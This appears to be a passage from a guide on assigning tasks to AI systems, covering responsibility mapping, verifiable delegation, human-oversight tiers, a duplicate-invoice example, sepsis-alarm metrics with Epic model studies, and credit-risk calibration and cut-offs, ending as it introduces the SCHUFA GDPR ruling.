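A list of tasks can omit something that somebody needed to do, even if every task on it meets the four criteria. To find such omissions, Ryan and colleagues draw a diagram of everyone's roles. It includes the actors and occurrences from the York framework, plus the resources that actors produce or use, such as a warning or a dataset. Labelled arrows show what type of responsibility an actor has for an occurrence, and whether an actor uses a resource, is subordinate to another actor or acts in another's place.

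In their simplest diagram, a car's AI system has the task of monitoring for pedestrians in its path. It produces a collision warning for the safety driver, who uses it and has the task of intervening. The team asks what could go wrong with each occurrence, using seven guidewords: insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated or conflicting, missing, early or late, and incorrect. For example, if the warning is late, the driver may intervene late and be blamed for a delay that began with the system.

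The method builds on work by Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville, whose list of faults includes responsibilities that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Ryan and colleagues looked for such faults in a program they were developing, which predicts whether a patient with type II diabetes has a high or low risk of a particular complication within six months. They found that nobody was assigned to check the software tools used to build it, although a bug in those tools could distort its predictions. They also found a duplicated task, because the program and the clinician both assess the patient and may disagree, so they gave priority to the clinician's expertise. The seven guidewords do not include "not communicated", but the diagram can also reveal that fault when no arrow connects a warning to someone who uses it.

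Because the exercise looked beyond the program's task, it also showed that many of the remedies for a wrong prediction were things for the clinician to do, such as discussing the prediction with the patient or looking at the program's explanation. Ryan and colleagues conclude that this could lengthen consultations and that the program might increase the clinician's burden instead of reducing it.

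Besides the diabetes program, they have applied the method to the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, whose causes investigators had already established. They say they still need to show that the method helps people find and fix real safety problems.

### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Once the task owner knows who does what, they can decide which jobs to give to an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect this decision, including complexity, cost and how serious a failure would be. Of these, verifiability and reversibility are the most useful for writing an assignment.

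Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. A mathematical proof in a formal language is easy to check, whereas open-ended research is not. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that nobody should delegate a task without a precise way to verify its outcome. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test.

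Suppose the care home's manager wants a weekly report on how well the residents sleep. She can split off the hours each resident spent in bed and the number of times each one got up, since anyone can check both against the sensor data. But however finely she splits the rest, no test could settle whether a resident's sleeping tablets still suit him. Tomašev and colleagues allow for such cases by reserving some parts of a task for people. They also accept that people may disagree about a subjective result even with a precise scoring guide, and that some errors come to light only long after someone has marked a task complete.

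The checker also needs the right information. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two situations leave exactly the same record but differ in the fact that matters, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Its example is a reference in a scientific paper. The authors, title, journal and year can look equally convincing whether or not the cited work exists, and only a search of the literature can settle it. Adding a second monitor that reads the same record would not help. Anyone writing an assignment should therefore decide what the checker will compare the result with, and make sure the checker has access to it.

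Tomašev and colleagues write mainly about AI agents that delegate tasks to other agents, and they describe delegation as transferring responsibility and accountability along with the task. Porter and colleagues would object to that description, but the splitting rule does not depend on it, because whether responsibility transfers does not affect how easy a result is to check.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no experiments. *DelegateEval* (2026) uses its approach to evaluate whole platforms for AI agents, including whether their agents keep producing verifiable results and honouring commitments over later tasks. Existing tools fall short of the ideal. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) describes contracts between AI agents and tests them mostly in simulation. Their success criteria are free text that no machine can verify, and they record a limit on how many times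 agents may pass a task on, which the software does not enforce.

### How much the system may do alone

Reversibility is how far someone can undo what the system has done. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. Delegating an irreversible step can still be reasonable if a check is possible, but the check has to come before the step.

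Li and colleagues use similar considerations to decide where people need to be involved. They rate each stage of a task high, medium or low on four things: how verifiable its output is, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how much people dispute its goal, and how much someone has to answer for the result. They then distinguish five kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Examples | Where people come in |
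|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs; reconciling settlements | They review the specification and the checking program in advance |
| Statistically auditable | Risk pre-screening; sorting content for review | They design regular audits of samples |
| Long and open-ended | Automated operations; autonomous driving | They handle exceptions, with checks at intervals and before irreversible actions |
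| Goal-generating | Research agendas; policy goals | Whoever has the authority sets and revises the goal |
| Needing someone to answer for it | Medical sign-off; court decisions | A person signs the final decision if the rules require it |

Different stages of one job can belong in different rows. For example, an automated check can establish whether a coding agent's program compiles, but a release that needs regulatory approval also needs a signature.

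Li and colleagues calculate how many steps a system can take between checks on a long task. If each step has a probability of at least *p* of being right, provided that all the earlier ones were right, then the probability that *L* steps in a row are right is at least *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For example, if *p* is 0.95, the chance of thirteen correct steps in a row is at least about 51%. A task owner who wants at least a 90% chance that every step between checks is right would then have to check after every two steps. The task owner would have to measure *p* for the system in question.

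The taxonomy helps less with sign-off than its last row suggests. It requires a signature where "governing rules require an answerable person", so a company whose payments fall under no such rule must decide which ones need a signature. A signature does not guarantee a better decision. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The stronger reason for a signature is that it identifies who answers for the decision, which is fair only if the signer has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse. The taxonomy rests on argument and other people's data, and its grades are judgements.

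How much a system may do alone should also depend on its record. In *HAIF* (Human–AI Integration Framework), Bara (2026) proposes that teams keep a delegation registry, a shared table that lists each type of task with its current tier, its owner, the evidence so far and the date of the last review. In the lowest of the four tiers, a person does the work with help from AI. In the second, the AI system produces the work and a person reviews all of it. In the third, people check only a sample, alongside automated checks. In the highest, the system works independently within set limits, with periodic audits.

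Bara recommends that a task complete at least three work cycles in the lowest tier before it moves up, then five in the next and eight in the one after, with no critical errors in the period under review. A task moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can demand a move down without approval. Bara deliberately made moving up harder than moving down, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

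Every output must also have a named human owner who answers for it and has enough time, skill and authority to reject it. If this person is not the task owner, the registry should list both names.

Under Bara's rules, a system with no record at a task counts as unproven, and if errors would have serious consequences, AI can't be used for that task at all. This is a flaw because the system can then never build up the record it needs. A team can get around this by first running the system on old cases, where its mistakes have no effect. Bara illustrates the framework with an imaginary software team, describes the thresholds as estimates and leaves field testing to future work.

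### What to put in writing

Taken together, these proposals suggest that a written assignment should have eight parts:

- the object, meaning the things the system has to work on;
- the trigger, meaning the event or time that starts the work;
- the standard for counting the task as done;
- what the system may do unaided;
- escalation, meaning which cases it must pass on, to whom and how soon;
- the records it must keep;
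- the task owner, by name;
- an expiry date.

The trigger and the expiry date are easy to forget because one-off jobs hardly need them. A coding agent starts when someone gives it a bug and stops when it returns the fix, but a system that monitors thirty bedrooms could keep running for years after the manager who set it up has left. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that, in high-stakes work, a system's access to sensitive data or controls should last only as long as the task.

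There is some experimental evidence on whether written assignments help. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, gave coding agents ten small tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a missing test. Some agents received a request like one a colleague might write. Others received a contract that set out the objective, what they were allowed to change, the evidence they had to supply and the criteria for accepting the work. Hidden tests then checked the results of all 64 runs.

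Every run passed, with or without a contract, and no agent went beyond its permitted files. The contracts changed the reports that came with the work. Reviewers rated the evidence as better under the contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and worse in none. Agents stated the known limitations of their work in 80% of runs with a contract and never without one. No agent described the remaining risks unless the instructions specifically asked for this. The contracts increased the amount of text the agents processed by 13% and the time they took by 38%.

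The tasks were too easy to show whether a contract prevents mistakes. The reviewers were also AI models from the same family as the agents, so the experiment does not show that people would find the work easier to review. The benefit was about twice as large for the weaker of the two models Schmalbach used, which suggests it may be smaller for today's stronger models. The experiment still gives task owners a good reason to ask for the records they want, because they may not get them otherwise.

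### Looking for duplicate invoices

Suppose that each month a company receives 8,000 supplier invoices of £50 or more, and about 40 of them are duplicates. The finance director buys an AI system and announces that it is "responsible for invoice accuracy". She mainly wants to find the duplicates before the company pays them. Duplicate payments to creditors are common enough that Audit Scotland (2026) lists £1.1 million of them among the savings from the latest National Fraud Initiative, which compares data from public bodies every two years.

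Her announcement is unclear, because an accurate invoice might be one with the right price, the right tax or the right bank details, or one for goods that arrived. "Accuracy" would also be a poor measure of success, because a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5% of the invoices. She therefore limits the task to duplicates and defines a duplicate as a second request for payment for the same delivery or service. The definition cannot require the two invoices to look identical. *Supervised machine learning techniques for data matching based on similarity metrics* (2020) explains that duplicate records often result from small differences in the fields, since invoices reach a company from many sources. A clerk might enter the same invoice as "INV-0417" one week and "INV 417" the next.

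An assignment suits its context only if the effort it takes is worth the money it saves. A clerk needs about five minutes to look into a suspected duplicate, so the finance director leaves invoices below £50 out of the assignment.

The task is not yet achievable because the system has access only to the invoices. Two invoices for £900 from the same timber merchant may cover one delivery billed twice or two deliveries of the same size, which is the problem of identical records that Li and colleagues describe. The system also needs access to purchase orders and delivery notes, and a clerk with time to deal with what it finds.

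Holding an invoice can also conflict with the company's promise to pay its suppliers within 30 days. A hold is fully reversible only until the due date, so the assignment needs a time limit on holds.

Ryan and colleagues' guidewords reveal one more fault. The timber merchant appears in the supplier list under two slightly different names, which makes its duplicates harder to find, and nobody has the task of merging such entries. The finance director gives that job to the purchasing team and then writes the following assignment.

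| Part | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Object | Every supplier invoice of £50 or more, compared with all invoices from the previous 24 months and their purchase orders and delivery notes |
| Trigger | The entry of an invoice, and again at 6 p.m. on the day before each payment run |
| Standard | Check each invoice within ten minutes of entry; flag at least 95 of 100 planted duplicates in a monthly test; wrongly hold no more than 120 invoices a month |
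| May do unaided | Put an invoice on hold and attach the suspected match; it may not pay, reject, change or delete an invoice, or contact a supplier |
| Escalation | Every hold goes to the duty clerk, and to the accounts manager after two working days or if payment is due within three; if the system cannot check an invoice, it tells the clerk before the payment run |
| Records | Both invoices, the details that matched, the time of the hold, and the clerk's decision and reason |
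| Task owner | The finance director, by name |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or its accounting software |

The finance director can see from the numbers what she is agreeing to. If the system finds 95% of the 40 real duplicates, it will miss about two a month. With 38 correct holds and up to 120 mistaken ones, the clerks will spend about thirteen hours a month on reviews, and only about one hold in four will be a real duplicate. If she thinks two missed duplicates are too many, she can ask for a higher detection rate, but the system will probably then hold more genuine invoices.

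The clerks review every hold, but nobody reviews the roughly 7,800 invoices that the system lets through each month. In Bara's terms, the holds belong in the tier where people check everything, and the rest belong in the tier where they check a sample. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20%. Here that would be nearly 1,600 invoices a month, and because only two duplicates are missed among all 7,800, most of these samples would contain none. The planted duplicates are a better test. Each month, the company's internal auditors alter copies of 100 old invoices and add them to a test copy of the files. The real miss rate may still be higher than the rate in the test, because real duplicates may differ in ways the auditors did not think of. The system has to pass the same test on last year's files before it handles any live invoices.

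Suppose the company pays a £4,000 invoice that it had already paid 26 months earlier. The original announcement would not settle whether the system had failed. Under the written assignment, the system did its task, because the earlier payment was outside the 24 months it had to search. The finance director chose that period, and she has to decide whether to extend it.

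## Giving an AI system a monitoring role

An AI system with a monitoring role has the task of detecting a defined condition in a defined stream of data, early enough for someone to act, and of alerting that person. Preventing or curing the condition is not part of the task, so a smoke alarm that wakes the family has done its job even if the house burns down. How early the system must detect the condition depends on how quickly delay causes harm. A finance director usually loses little if a system finds a duplicate invoice a day late, but a monitor on a hospital ward has less time because a patient may get worse while nobody is looking.

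Hospital alarms for sepsis show how hard even this limited task can be. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects nearly 49 million people a year worldwide and kills about 11 million, according to estimates cited in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Studies cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hundreds of US hospitals therefore run programs that keep recalculating each patient's risk and alert staff when it passes a cut-off.

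### What the standard should measure

A standard for a monitor needs at least five measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the cases it is supposed to watch that it can actually assess |
| Sensitivity | Among the cases with the condition, the share for which it raises an alarm |
| False alarm rate | Among the cases without the condition, the share for which it raises an alarm |
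| Lead time | The time between the alarm and a stated event, such as the onset of the condition |
| Time out of service | The share of the time when it cannot do the task, whether or not anyone has noticed |

A good figure on one measure can hide a problem with another. For example, researchers often calculate sensitivity only for the cases that the monitor could assess. If a monitor covers 95% of patients, detects 90% of the sepsis cases among them and is running 99% of the time, it catches about 85% of all sepsis cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99), assuming these figures are independent.

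Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because someone has to find the cases that the monitor missed. Researchers usually identify sepsis from records of blood cultures and antibiotics. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this method leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If the monitor and the staff both miss a patient, the miss does not lower the measured sensitivity.

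The standard must also define what counts as one case. A program that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes does so 96 times a day. If each calculation had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of patients without sepsis would set off at least one alarm within a day. The real figure would be lower because a patient's successive scores tend to be similar, but a rate per calculation still means something very different from a rate per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises most studies of these programs for not validating them comprehensively, since many assess results only per patient.

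### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 cases, of which 1% have the condition. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The monitor finds 90 cases and misses 10, but only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. This share is the monitor's precision, which medical papers call its positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of cases with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

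precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the condition is rare, (1 − *p*) is close to 1, so the false alarm rate has a large effect on precision. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase precision only to about 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would increase it to about 27%.

Someone has to respond to all 585 alarms. If each takes ten minutes, that is 97.5 hours of work, including 82.5 hours on false alarms. A nurse who answers ten alarms in a row has about a one in five chance of finding no real case. After many false alarms, staff tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. A nurse may do this without being careless, because she has other patients who certainly need her.

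If the staff answer only 40% of the alarms and cannot tell which ones are real, they will reach about 36 of the 100 people with the condition. The monitor still meets a standard of 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarms. The arrangement fails because the task owner never checked whether the staff could handle 585 alarms.

The task owner can avoid this by first working out how much time staff have. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how Duke University Hospital did this with its Sepsis Watch program. Before the launch, the Sepsis Watch team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and it considered the number of alerts when setting the cut-off. A cut-off should also reflect the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, which is a question of risk evaluation.

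### What silence means

In the worked example, a case without an alarm has about a one in 940 chance of having the condition (10 out of 9,415) if the monitor is working. If the monitor has stopped working, the chance is still one in 100, but a nurse cannot tell this from the screen, because it shows no alarm in either situation.

A heartbeat signal helps to distinguish a monitor that has found no problems from one that has stopped running. This is a short message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, while it is running. A separate program alerts a technician if several messages in a row fail to arrive, since a crashed monitor cannot report its own crash.

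A monitor can keep sending heartbeats while it works from old data. Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, so it was out of service for about 29 hours. In one of the four incidents, the data had stopped updating. A heartbeat should therefore include the time of the newest data. The Duke team built one tool to check the connection to the hospital's records and another to display daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs.

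Neither check shows that the monitor would raise an alarm if a patient needed one. To test this, the hospital can plant invented patient records with readings that should set off an alarm, as the auditors did with duplicate invoices. These records can test every step from the data to the nurse's phone. Each one needs a label that the model does not use but the nurse can see, so that nobody goes looking for a patient who does not exist.

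A daily test should use an obvious case. A working monitor will almost always detect it, so a miss is good evidence of a fault. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital needs a larger set of cases, as in the monthly invoice test, and should include difficult ones.

A monitor may also raise no alarm because it had too little information. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called COMPOSER that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. This reduces false alarms, but the program then doesn't cover those patients, so the written assignment should specify who looks at them.

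### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays there in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

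About 12% of the alerts were real, close to the 15% in the worked example. Sepsis was seven times as common as the condition in the example, which offset the model's low sensitivity of 33%. The false alarm rate works out at about 17%.

The Michigan team also calculated the model's AUROC, a common measure of how well a program ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model scored 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three independent studies and found an average of 0.65, and it says Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. A hospital cannot use the AUROC alone as a standard, because it does not show how many alarms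 staff will get or how many will be real.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly about what the model was supposed to detect. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities, and criticised Epic for relying on billing codes. One of the researchers nevertheless said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

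### Alarms that repeat what doctors already suspect

The timing of onset matters because an alarm adds little once a doctor has recognised sepsis. The first Epic model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. The model could then appear to predict sepsis when it was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion.

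A later Michigan study tested this by using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy was then no better than a coin toss. Dutta and colleagues give the AUROC as 0.62 overall and 0.47 before treatment began.

A hospital should measure an alarm's lead time against when staff would otherwise have acted. If it measures only against when the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, it may count an alarm as early even though the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

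### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. They chose a cut-off for each health system that gave 60% sensitivity and compared the other measures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
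| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time before clinicians recognised sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It also gave staff some warning before they ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a test for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. These warning times cover only the cases the model caught.

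The first row of the table shows a coverage problem. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, so patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count had no usable score. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. Staff might have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without the model, since they were already ill when they arrived. But a hospital would be wrong to expect the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases.

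Oregon had three times MetroHealth's false alarm rate, yet a larger share of its alarms were real because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get very different results. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

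The precision figures count each visit once. When the researchers instead counted every score above the cut-off as an alert, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

One weakness of the study is that the model was already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers then use those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert can be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

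Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the second version silently. For five and a half months in 2024, it calculated scores for patients at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, but staff did not see them. The researchers then assessed the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases in 198,494 visits | Share of alarms that were real | Median lead time |
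|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model's sensitivity was 82% and its false alarm rate 19% under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it. More than a fifth of all visits would have set off an alarm. A manager who asks only whether the model "detects sepsis" could get three different answers from the same data, so whoever assigns the task has to specify the definition of sepsis.

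The silent test also produced mixed results on timing. Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC did not fall when the researchers used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. The new model therefore seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, though it may still depend on them in part.

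### Getting someone to respond

An early, accurate alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to alarm fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

Staff have responded much more often to some rival systems. TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, ran at five hospitals for two years. Doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At two emergency departments in San Diego, COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor. Boussina and colleagues found that nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without acknowledging them. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts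 a month, so they had much less reason to tire of them. Acknowledging an alert takes less effort than evaluating a patient, so these response rates are not strictly comparable.

It also matters who receives an alert. At Duke, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the Sepsis Watch screen and called the emergency department. To make sure that patients got their treatment, she at first called the nurse in charge of intake, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team later had her call the patient's own nurse instead, because that nurse would give the antibiotics.

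The evidence that such arrangements save lives is encouraging but mostly not from randomised trials. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER's introduction and estimated that it reduced hospital mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The reduction was significant at only one of the two sites. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the estimate comes from the researchers' statistical model, which predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER.

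Patients had lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert, but clinicians may have confirmed alerts more readily for some kinds of patient than for others. The evidence for BIAlert-Sepsis, a Spanish program, has similar limitations. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) reports that the share of sepsis patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4% after the program was introduced, but the comparison covers more than a decade, during which other care may also have changed.

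Randomised studies have mainly shown faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a Thai trial in which alerts increased the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In a second study, with 598 patients at one centre, a warning in the patient's record and an automatic message to a pharmacist reduced the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital.

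Boussina and colleagues appear to cite that second study as a success for Epic's original score. If so, a monitor with poor accuracy elsewhere helped patients when a pharmacist was ready to act on its alarms. The result comes from one hospital, and *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* (2026) concludes that automated screening has not consistently improved care or outcomes. According to Guideline Central's summary (2026), the 2026 international sepsis guideline recommends screening as part of a hospital programme that also includes standard procedures for treatment.

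### Missed, late and ignored alarms

Suppose a patient on a monitored ward dies of sepsis and no doctor treated her in time. The monitor may have failed to raise an alarm, raised one too late, or raised one that nobody answered.

If the monitor had the data it needed but raised no alarm, it failed at its task in this patient's case. It may still have met its standard, because a standard of 90% sensitivity allows for one miss in ten. The hospital has to look at many cases to find out whether the monitor is missing more than that. If the monitor never received a blood count and could not assess her without one, the fault lies in its coverage, and the task owner should have arranged for someone else to check such patients.

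A late alarm also counts as a failure if the standard says how early an alarm must come. The hospital can require an alert within 15 minutes of certain readings, which anyone can check for a single patient. It can also require a median lead time of three hours before onset, which it can check only over many patients. An alarm that never reaches the nurse's phone is a failure too, even if the fault lies in the phone network rather than the model, because alerting her is part of the task.

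If the alarm reached the right nurse in time and she did not respond, the monitor did its task in this case. It may still have failed to meet another part of its standard by raising too many false alarms on other patients. If its false alarms were within the limit, the hospital should ask whether the limit was reasonable and whether the nurse had time to respond. A more sensitive monitor could make matters worse by giving her even more alarms to answer.

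## Giving an AI system a risk evaluation role

An AI system with a risk evaluation role is assigned to estimate how likely a defined event is in a particular case, such as a borrower failing to repay a loan within three years. The sepsis programs also raise alarms, but a risk evaluator only has to supply the estimate. Someone else is supposed to decide what to do about it.

### The standard for an estimate

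One outcome rarely shows whether an estimate was good. If a system estimates a borrower's risk of default at 2% and she defaults, the estimate may still have been right, since about one in fifty borrowers with that risk will default. The standard for judging the system's estimates therefore has to apply to many cases together.

Risk estimates are calibrated if the event happens about as often as they imply. For example, it should happen in about 20% of the cases scored 20%. A bank could check its system's calibration by comparing the estimates with what happened to, say, 10,000 loans.

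| Estimated risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 57 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 125 | 131 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 148 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 161 |

The system is well calibrated for low risks but understates high ones. Loans scored 10% defaulted about 15% of the time, and loans scored 20% defaulted about 32% of the time. A smaller bank with only 100 loans scored 20% might not notice, because even if the scores were accurate, the number of defaults would fall anywhere from 12 to 28 about 95% of the time. That range would be wider in a recession, when many borrowers default together.

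The estimates have to discriminate as well as be calibrated. Discrimination means that borrowers who later default tend to get higher estimates than those who repay. A system that gave every borrower an estimate of 5% would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of them defaulted, but the bank could not use it to choose between them. The AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged, because the borrowers would still be ranked in the same order.

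Both properties hold only for the kinds of cases the system was tested on. If the bank tested it only on people with salaries, the bank should instruct it in the written assignment to pass self-employed applicants to a loan officer without giving an estimate. A system can also be calibrated overall but wrong about particular groups. For example, the applicants it scores at 20% might consist of one group whose real risk is 10% and an equally large group whose real risk is 30%.

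Lenders have a further difficulty because they only see whether people repay if they lend to them. A bank that never lends to anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 5% cannot tell from its own records whether its estimates of 20% are right. To find out, it would have to lend to some of these people or use other lenders' records.

### From an estimate to a cut-off

Estimating a risk is different from accepting it. Two banks may agree that a borrower has an 8% risk of default, but one may lend to her while the other refuses because they differ about which mistakes they can tolerate.

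Let *p* be the probability that the borrower will default. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which here means refusing someone who would have repaid, and *M* the cost of a missed case, which means lending to someone who defaults. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank refuses the loan, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because refusing is a mistake only if the borrower would have repaid. If it lends, its expected cost is *pM*. It should therefore refuse when

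*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the bank would earn £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and lose £9,500 on one that she doesn't. The ratio of these costs is 1 to 19, so the cut-off is a default risk of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. At 5%, refusing and lending both have an expected cost of £475. At 10%, refusing has an expected cost of £450 and lending has one of £950.

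The cut-off is a little higher when acting costs something even if it is correct. A welfare office, for example, pays for every investigation, including those that find a mistake. If each investigation costs 1 and a missed mistake costs 19, the office should investigate when 19*p* is greater than 1, so when the probability of a mistake, *p*, is above about 5.3%.

The calculation also works in reverse. A manager who sets a cut-off of 20% treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, even if she has never compared the two. The formula works only if the system's scores are calibrated. With the system in the table, a bank with a cut-off of 12% would lend to people scored 10%, although their real risk is about 15%.

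The bank can get the £500 and £9,500 figures from its accounts, but the accounts don't show whose losses should count. A refused borrower may lose a car she needs to get to work. If the bank values that loss at £1,500 and adds it to its own, a false alarm costs £2,000 and the cut-off rises to about 17%. If the bank also counts the harm that debt does to borrowers who default, the cut-off comes down again. More repayment data would improve the estimates of risk, but it would not determine which of these losses the bank should count.

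Setting the cut-off and weighing the consequences behind it are value judgements that belong to the task owner. The written assignment should therefore record the cut-off separately from the standard for the estimates, along with the consequences weighed and the name of the person who made these judgements.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In practice, the estimate and the decision can be hard to separate, as a German case shows. SCHUFA, a private company, sells credit scores to banks, phone companies and other businesses. It holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations. A score is the probability that a person will meet a commitment such as repaying a loan, and SCHUFA calculates it from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics.

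The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on these scores in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score was itself a decision.

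The question mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article bans, in principle, any decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

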